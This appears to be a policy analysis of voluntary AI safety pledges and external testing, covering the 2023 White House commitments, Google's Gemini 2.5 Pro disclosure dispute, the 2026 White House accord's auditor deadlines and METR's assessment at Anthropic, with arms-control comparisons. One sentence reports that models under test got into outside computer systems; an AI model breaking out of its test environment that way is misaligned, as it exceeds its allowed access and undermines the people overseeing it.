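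In July the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for evidence on every item for each of the 16 companies, making 480 decisions in all. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

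The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Three of the items are about red-teaming: whether the company did it internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. A separate item is about whether the company shared information with governments. Each item is worth one point or nothing, so a company can earn the same point for a contractor's short visit as for months of testing by a government institute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring loses this kind of information. The scores are therefore a poor measure of the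 depth of access, which matters most in an access pledge.

A company could also score zero either because it did nothing or because it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues note that a company may have security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its weights, so the 17% may partly reflect discretion. The scores could also be too high, because the evidence for each point came from the company. And they don't show whether the pledge changed anything, since a company that already hired outside testers in 2022 would get the point for continuing.

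Wang and colleagues conclude that the main fault was the design, because the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing.

### Seoul and Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to eight written commitments on the severe risks of advanced AI. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, one aim was for the developers' approach to safety to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". The word "appropriately" is open to wide interpretation, but critics now had a text they could cite against a signatory.

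On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that this broke the promise Google had made at the White House to publish a report with every major new model. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager". Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part in the testing. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate", as quoted in Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

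Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the campaign group PauseAI had published the letter. The signatories asked the company to clarify its commitments on working with government testers and to set a timetable for future safety reports, according to MLex (2025).

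The post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* quotes what Google then told TIME magazine. Google said it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, but that AISI received it only after the release on 25 March. Politico had singled out Google in 2024 for giving early access, but a year later Google did not give AISI early access to its most capable model.

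Whether that broke a promise depends partly on what counts as a release. Google first made the model public as a "preview". A developer that treats a preview as part of testing can say that a government given the model during the preview has it before the real launch, even though the public has it too. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were worried about Google's new way of releasing models. A pledge of pre-deployment access should therefore define deployment as the first time anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model.

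A developer can also avoid breaking a pledge by rewriting it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, found that companies had weakened their earlier pledges. If a company weakens its policy before it has to grant access, it can comply with the new version, and outsiders will notice the change only if they have kept a copy of the old one.

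### The early pledges against the three tests

None of these pledges was binding in the sense used here. Breaking them carried no penalty, so compliance depended on reputation and on the possibility that an angry government would legislate. In its January 2025 reply, the British government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but that October the minister Kanishka Narayan still described testing as voluntary. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, added that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, though that figure combines tests before and after deployment.

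Companies sometimes give access without being bound to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks worldwide. AISI got access and published its findings six days after the announcement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The United States' own institute had begun signing testing agreements with developers in 2024. That year, Anthropic had been on Politico's list of companies that had not let AISI in. By 2026 AISI had a strong technical team and security experts took its findings seriously, so Anthropic had more to gain from involving it. But Anthropic still decided which governments could test the model, and it could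 decide differently next time.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the missing model card was easier to detect than AISI's late access to the model. Anyone could see that the card was missing, and Fortune reported it within 15 days. It took five months to establish the late access, and the information came from Google, although AISI had known all along. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for its next test has good reason not to embarrass them, so a pledge is much easier to monitor if it allows the tester to publish the date access began.

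The pledges also did little to prevent postponement. A developer that promises access "before release" still chooses the release date and can launch whether or not the tester has finished. A default rule could have closed this gap, for instance by requiring the developer to delay the launch or to announce publicly that no government had tested the model. The Seoul commitments came closest to a fixed date, because the developers promised to report on their progress by a summit in France in early 2025, which no single company could move. But a company could deliver that report on time without letting anyone outside see a model.

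## The 2026 White House accord and its deadline for hiring auditors

After Bletchley, the United States, unlike Britain, signed a separate testing agreement with each developer. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, in August 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. So a new government can change the terms of access, even if the developer was content with the old ones.

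CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which is more than AISI was asking for in 2023. NIST did not name the models or say how long the testers had with each.

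### The June order and the August framework

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

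The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold chosen by the director of the National Security Agency. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to other trusted partners.

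The words "up to" make thirty days a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still complies with the order. The end of the window is better drafted. The window comes before any other trusted partner gets the model, so a developer can't count access during a public preview as early access. But the developer still picks the release date, and Trump made clear in the order that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

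Within three days, OpenAI had promised to comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Meta had not joined by late June, and the White House publicly called on it to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others were doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A voluntary scheme can therefore put some pressure on a company that stays out, provided people know which companies have joined.

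Officials finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that talks on the next steps had begun. The tests measure how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, so a developer could complete the process without anyone examining whether its model deceives users or could help someone make a pathogen.

The order gives no named role to CAISI, which had the most experience with this work. CAISI's closest link to the order is that the commerce secretary is consulted through NIST's director. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions from Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter about the omission. American developers thus have two channels for giving the government early access, and a pledge of "government testing" could refer to either.

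### Secret tests

The order classifies the benchmarking process and lets the government accept nondisclosure terms when it examines a model. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, releases a powerful new model and nobody mentions a government review. An outsider can't tell whether the model fell below the NSA's threshold, Larkfield declined to take part, or the NSA spent thirty days with the model and found it alarming.

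There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would ruin the test, and criminals could use a list of hacking tasks that models can do. Neither reason applies to the fact that a test took place. The government could publish the dates when it received each model and when testing stopped, without revealing any questions. This would be a version of the third-party reporting that Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control.

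Without such a list, the government has a high chance of detecting a broken promise, and everyone else has almost none. Larkfield then loses public reputation only if officials expose the broken promise, and they may have reasons not to, since they also buy the companies' products. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White House was working out with companies in August, while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

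### What the six companies signed

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got into outside computer systems. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House and signed a short agreement with six of them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text.

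Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and is listed as SpaceX in the December statement. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

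Each company committed itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
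4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only the third layer lets in anyone from outside, and its wording is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If Larkfield's only safeguard against biological weapons is a filter that blocks any request containing the word "anthrax", and the filter blocks every such request, then it is operating as intended, even though anyone could get around it with a synonym. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, so a determined auditor could object, but the accord doesn't define "robust".

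The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. According to the text, the layers will nevertheless give the public confidence in the technology. For that to happen, people would have to trust a company's directors to pass on bad news about the company.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no means of enforcing it. In December, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". In the keep-or-break condition, the penalty F is therefore zero, and the only deterrent to breaking the promise is R, the reputation a company would lose.

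R is probably higher here than it was after Bletchley. This time there is a published text, signed by six executives and the president, so breaking it would embarrass particular people. But someone would have to accuse them of breaking it, and the obvious accuser is the president, who praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the signing. He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the accord requires outside auditors.

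The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as if its work were done, a view that would give him little reason to look for breaches.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser than the White House accord. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. A company that never admits a tester can say that testing was not appropriate, and critics could not show that it broke its promise. The accord has no such qualifier, so a signatory without an auditor has plainly broken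 its promise. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft only the French one.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps run its working group on the accord. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments that came out of the meeting.

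| Due | Commitment | What an outsider can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company and the auditor both confirm a contract | What the auditor may see, when it finishes and what it may publish |
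| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement | Whether the company keeps to dates that it chose itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the committee found |

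Hiring the auditor is the easiest commitment to verify. The board meeting is the weakest, because a company that only promised to "aim" for a meeting by 31 January can miss the date without breaking its word.

The companies set no dates for giving the auditor access, finishing the audit, or publishing its findings. The January dates concern the companies' own standards and directors, not the audit.

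The order of the dates is also awkward, because the accord requires a company to hire an auditor to check its controls a month before minimum standards for those controls are due. The board committee may then meet to review compliance before the auditor has settled standards to work with. An early start might let auditors influence the standards, but it could equally give a company a reason to keep its auditor waiting until February.

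The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post mentions only "an external auditor". The independence requirement presumably still applies, since the accord still stands. But a company in a hurry might choose a firm that already earns large consulting fees from it, which would be external but not independent.

OpenAI had arguably met the hiring deadline before it was set, through its November agreements with four assessors. Anthropic could cite its arrangements with Accenture and METR, although METR was not strictly hired, since it took no payment for its assessment that autumn. When Stan's article appeared on 6 December, the companies still had more than three weeks until the deadline.

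The Trump administration has not always met deadlines that carry no penalty. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department evaluation of state AI laws was late. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for AI reporting and transparency, but only 90 days after Commerce had identified the laws it objected to, so the late evaluation delayed the FCC's work too, though nobody had decided to delay it. An audit that begins "once the controls are in place" could be delayed in the same way if the controls are late.

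The task force could supply some of the missing pressure. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that it formally began work on 15 October, with 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last of the accord's dates, which would be a natural time for officials to publish who had complied. The task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but the warning concerned reports of incidents, and the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

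### When Washington asked companies not to share

A government can stop a willing developer from keeping a promise of outside access. The same administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, but it withdrew the request in October 2026. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account, which relied on the Telegraph. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

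This is the last of the five failures described at the start, in which a third party obstructs the promisor. Anthropic had given AISI its Mythos model in April, so it was evidently willing to give British testers access. Developers could have refused the request, since it was not a legal ban, but it came from the government that buys their products and decides whether to regulate them. Few companies would risk that relationship to keep a voluntary promise to another country.

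AISI would have found it hard to tell whether the request had obstructed a developer or given it an excuse to avoid early testing it had never liked, because the developer's behaviour would have looked the same either way. Meta's 2024 argument that an American company should answer only to American rules would have suited a reluctant developer.

The obstacle went away because the US government changed its position, and nothing in the developers' pledges to Britain had made that more likely. A better pledge could at least have limited the damage. It could require the developer to tell the tester immediately about any government request to withhold a model, so that silence would mean there had been no request. It could also give the tester extra time after release for every day lost before it. Neither term would override an American ban, but the government would find it harder to make an informal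 request quietly.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, one of the signatories, was already giving an outsider much more access than the accord requires. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, they held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

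METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. It also published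 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason for the redactions is serious, because if Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of research, describing it would help every competitor, including those with weaker safety practices. But the same reason would cover almost any good evidence about the speed of a company's research, and Anthropic decided what it covered. The arrangement would be easier to trust if a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and report only whether the redactions were justified.

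Even so, the public learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had published a risk report stating that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The factor was important because Anthropic's safety policy treats fast enough acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning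 threshold.

METR's earlier access to Anthropic had been narrower. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the company's February 2026 report, the non-public evidence included an internal review, some monitoring results, the questions from a staff survey and five passages missing from the public version. A company can choose which documents of this kind to share. In the autumn METR could also question the people who produced such documents, and it is much harder for a company to mislead consistently through fifteen employees than through one document.

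This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-2 audit, but limited to a single question. One signatory could meet the December deadline with an audit of this kind and another with a contract for a three-day visit, and the White House's list would mark both the same way. Whether a company signed the accord also doesn't show whether it admits evaluators. Amazon did not sign, yet METR names it as a past partner in pilot risk assessments.

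### The case for voluntary pacts

Voluntary pacts are quick to arrange. The companies took just over nine weeks to go from signing the accord to agreeing on dates, while Congress remained at an impasse over AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had helped make an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. A law based on those recommendations might now require tests for the wrong dangers, whereas CAISI and the developers drafted their agreements to be flexible.

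They can also make later regulation easier. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the June order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. If Congress later makes testing compulsory, officials will already have the tests and the experience to run it. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

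Access that depends on developers' consent has produced nontrivial results, including CAISI's 40 evaluations and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. An invited evaluator may also learn more in interviews than one the staff see as an adversary, though the developer can withdraw the invitation.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects this approach. He argued after the signing that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. His objection applies directly to audits, since a developer that pays for an audit and delays a launch because of it bears the whole expense, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

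Defenders can answer that companies cooperate because they fear something worse. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Fear of a law can deter a company as a penalty would, but only if breaking the pledge makes the law noticeably more likely. Suppose a strict law would cost Larkfield 1,000 and a proper audit would cost it 100. If skipping the audit raises the chance of the law by two percentage points, the expected cost of skipping is 20, so Larkfield skips the audit. The audit would be worth paying for only if skipping it raised the chance by at least ten points.

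In the summer of 2026, two points looked more accurate than ten. Trump had just cut the review window by two-thirds and ruled out using his order to require licences, and he still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed in September. By October, Reuters thought his position appeared to be shifting, because his task force had told developers they must report security incidents. The companies will decide how much to show their new auditors partly by guessing how far his position will shift.

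## North Korea and the test-ban treaty: inspections that waited for a later event

The White House accord sets a date for six companies to hire an auditor but no date for giving the auditor access. Arms control shows how long such access can be delayed. In 1994 North Korea promised to answer inspectors' questions about its past nuclear activities once a power-station project was far enough along, but it never did. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows inspections of suspected test sites only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine still haven't.

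### How North Korea came to owe an inspection

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body affiliated with the United Nations, uses to make sure that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The country declares all its nuclear material, and the agency checks the declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and visits.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons, in December 1985. The treaty gives a new member eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, until April 1992, and missing the deadline had no automatic consequence.

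North Korea made its declaration in May 1992. GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a study by the US Congress's auditing agency, cites unverified public accounts that North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium, separated from defective fuel rods on a single occasion. Ninety grams is far too little for a bomb. But the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions since 1989, so it probably had more than it declared.

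The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's director general invoked a "special inspection", a procedure in the safeguards agreement for investigating material and sites that a country hasn't declared. North Korea refused that too, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. In May 1994, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its one working power reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June to calm the crisis, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed a four-part deal, the Agreed Framework.

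### Article IV.3

Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea would freeze and later dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium, and their related plants. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by "a target date of 2003". It would also supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea gave up. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to build the reactors.

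The freeze was due within a month, but the inspection of North Korea's past nuclear activity had no set date. Article IV.3 required North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the delivery of "key nuclear components", which the reactors needed to run.

In the *State Dept Daily Briefing* (1998), a US official described the second half of that condition as a "flat prohibition" on supplying the parts until North Korea had explained the discrepancy. The reactors were a hostage in the sense discussed earlier, since the Americans and their allies would withhold what North Korea wanted until it complied.

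The first half was the weak point because it tied the inspection to construction by others. GAO warned in 1998 that delays to the reactor project could delay the IAEA's work correspondingly. The project was already late by then. The two sides had meant to conclude a supply contract within about six months, but KEDO and North Korea took nearly fourteen, signing it in December 1995. Builders broke ground in August 1997, but a year later there was still no formal delivery schedule. The main construction phase began in February 2000. When workers poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, the key nuclear parts were due in mid-2005, two years after both reactors were supposed to be running.

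The clause also set a deadline for finishing the inspections but no date for starting them. In September 2000 the IAEA worked out that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's declaration. To finish by mid-2005, it would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002, before the first reactor had any concrete. North Korea could reply, with some justice, that no significant portion of the project was complete yet. But if North Korea waited until a significant portion was complete, the half-built reactors would stand idle for years while inspectors worked, and it would count that as another American delay. For this reason, US officials pressed for an early start in 2002. According to *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, a chronology by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the North Koreans were reluctant partly because they feared that Washington would renege on the reactors.

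Tying a promise to an event the promisor does not control is supposed to stop the promisor from postponing it. North Korea did not control KEDO's building schedule, but the protection failed because the schedule depended on the countries that wanted the inspection. Suppose Larkfield agrees to open its weights "once the government's secure testing centre is substantially complete". If the government then cuts the centre's budget, Larkfield can keep its weights closed without breaking its promise.

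Deferral also gave North Korea a way to justify refusals. Before October 1994, it was in breach of its safeguards agreement. That November, the UN Security Council insisted, as the IAEA records, that the agreement was still binding and that the freeze was a voluntary addition. But North Korea could now point to the Agreed Framework, signed by the United States, which postponed full compliance. When the IAEA asked to monitor the tanks of liquid nuclear waste at the plutonium plant, North Korea answered that this should wait for the later verification. It also tried to delay the preservation of evidence, arguing that the IAEA's proposals for preserving information should be linked to progress on the Agreed Framework (UN Security Council, 1996). Meanwhile, the evidence was deteriorating. From 1995 onwards, the IAEA warned that any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost", and that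 measurements of the older fuel rods would become less accurate with delay.

There were good reasons to accept some delay. The disputed plutonium already existed, whereas the frozen plants could otherwise have produced more every year, and a former US defence secretary testified that North Korea had expected to finish its two larger reactors in 1995 and 1996. Insisting on the special inspections first might also have prolonged a confrontation that had raised fears of war. These reasons justify putting the inspections second, but they are a weaker excuse for not setting a date or for not securing the waste tanks and fuel rods at the outset.

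### What monitoring the freeze achieved

IAEA inspectors reached the frozen sites on 23 November 1994, about a month after the signing. They confirmed that the three working plants had shut down and that construction of the two larger reactors had stopped. The agency then kept inspectors in North Korea continuously for eight years. They put tamper-indicating seals on equipment, ran cameras and visited with twenty minutes to an hour of notice. At the unfinished reactors, they compared new photographs with a set taken at the start. The IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five facilities.

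American contractors also packed most of the reactor's 8,000 spent fuel rods into steel cans for storage. Inspectors could check that the rods were used fuel, but North Korea would not let them measure the plutonium inside.

North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only about half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for the other, although it had been due to finish the first reactor within a year or so. The agency could not rule out a hidden stock of blocks. North Korea also ran some of the plutonium-separating equipment briefly each month, saying it wanted to keep the equipment working in case the deal collapsed.

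The monitoring worked far better than Article IV.3, partly because it had a date and a list of buildings. North Korea also received oil for it from January 1995, so it was rewarded while it was giving access. And inspectors could learn few secrets from idle plants, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states accept inspections more readily when inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check. The waste tanks and fuel rods, by contrast, could have shown whether North Korea had lied in 1992.

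Another episode shows how quickly access can come when both sides want something now. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that thousands of workers were digging an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first refused a visit, then asked for a million tons of grain in exchange. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans visit the whole site more than once, and the United States committed to food aid and better relations. That May, fifteen inspectors measured the tunnels and took soil and water samples. They found no reactor or plutonium plant, and a second visit a year later found nothing new.

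The Americans publicly pressed for access in September 1998 and got it eight months later, while the inspection promised in 1994 was still years away. But a government that receives aid in return for an inspection has some reason to let its next tunnel look suspicious. Visits to one mountain also could not rule out secret work elsewhere.

### How the deal collapsed, and who defaulted

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO suspended oil shipments from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January. It reported its first nuclear test in October 2006. The IAEA never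 managed to verify the 1992 declaration.

According to the American account, North Korea took the oil while secretly developing another way to make a bomb, and had obstructed the IAEA throughout. North Korea's account starts earlier. *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* (Diamond, 1998) reported its complaint that Washington had not eased sanctions and had let both the reactors and the oil shipments fall behind schedule. In 2001 North Korea demanded compensation for electricity lost to the reactor delays. After the oil stopped, it said the Americans had left it no choice.

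Both accounts are partly true. The reactors were years late, though 2003 was only a target and North Korea caused some of the delay, first by objecting to a South Korean design and later through the Kumchang-ri dispute. North Korea had a stronger complaint about the oil. Congress eliminated the funding for it after North Korea tested a missile in August 1998, although the Agreed Framework did not cover missiles. The administration later recommitted to the shipments.

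The American case is stronger on enrichment. The freeze covered only the graphite-moderated reactors and related plants, so North Korea could argue that it had kept to that part. But it had also promised to remain in the NPT and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants. North Korea later denied having admitted to an enrichment programme. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant, which makes the denial hard to believe but doesn't establish how far the work had gone by 2002.

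The Agreed Framework named nobody to settle such a dispute, and the IAEA had not signed it. Each government decided for itself whether the other had defaulted. Because most steps depended on earlier ones, one late step gave both governments a reason to stop.

### The 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for a worldwide network of sensors, a process for asking a country to explain a suspicious event, and on-site inspections if the explanation is unsatisfactory. According to the treaty text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), the treaty becomes binding 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations.

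Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) by CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. But Tonga isn't on the list, and only 35 of the listed states have ratified. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't. The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012.

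The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, lowering the number of ratifications. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Moscow gave the American failure to ratify as its reason.

A requirement for 44 separate approvals is hard to meet even when no state is hostile. If each state had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41%. At 95% each, it would be about 10%. The decisions aren't independent, as Russia's shows. A state that holds out may hope for concessions or prefer that the treaty never take effect.

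The rule was meant to bring in the countries able to test, since without them a test ban would mostly bind countries that were never going to test. That is a reason to want China and the United States in the treaty, but it doesn't explain why Egypt's absence should prevent Japan and Germany from inspecting each other.

The negotiators foresaw delay. If the treaty had not come into force after three years, the states that had ratified could meet to decide "by consensus" how to speed things up, and could keep meeting until it did. The fourteenth conference took place in September 2025. In its declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the conference regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states and urged them to ratify. If they still don't, the default is another meeting, and the treaty's amendment procedure can't remove the obstacle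 because states can use it only after entry into force.

### Why the sensors run and the inspectors wait

The monitoring network works anyway. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

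The monitoring network already runs because the treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force. Nobody can build hundreds of stations in the 180 days after the last ratification, so a preparatory commission began work in 1997, with a staff and a budget, and has operated the network provisionally as it grew. Host countries consent to the stations one by one, and some hosts are themselves hold-outs, such as China, where the commission certified another station in 2025. Governments also benefit from the data before the treaty takes effect, for example through tsunami warnings. A seismometer can also detect an explosion in a neighbouring country without that country's permission.

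An inspection team does need permission. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a six-week rehearsal that about 250 experts began in the Namibian desert in October 2026, with some 150 tonnes of equipment. The organisation held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It has trained people and written manuals for thirty years but has never carried out a real inspection.

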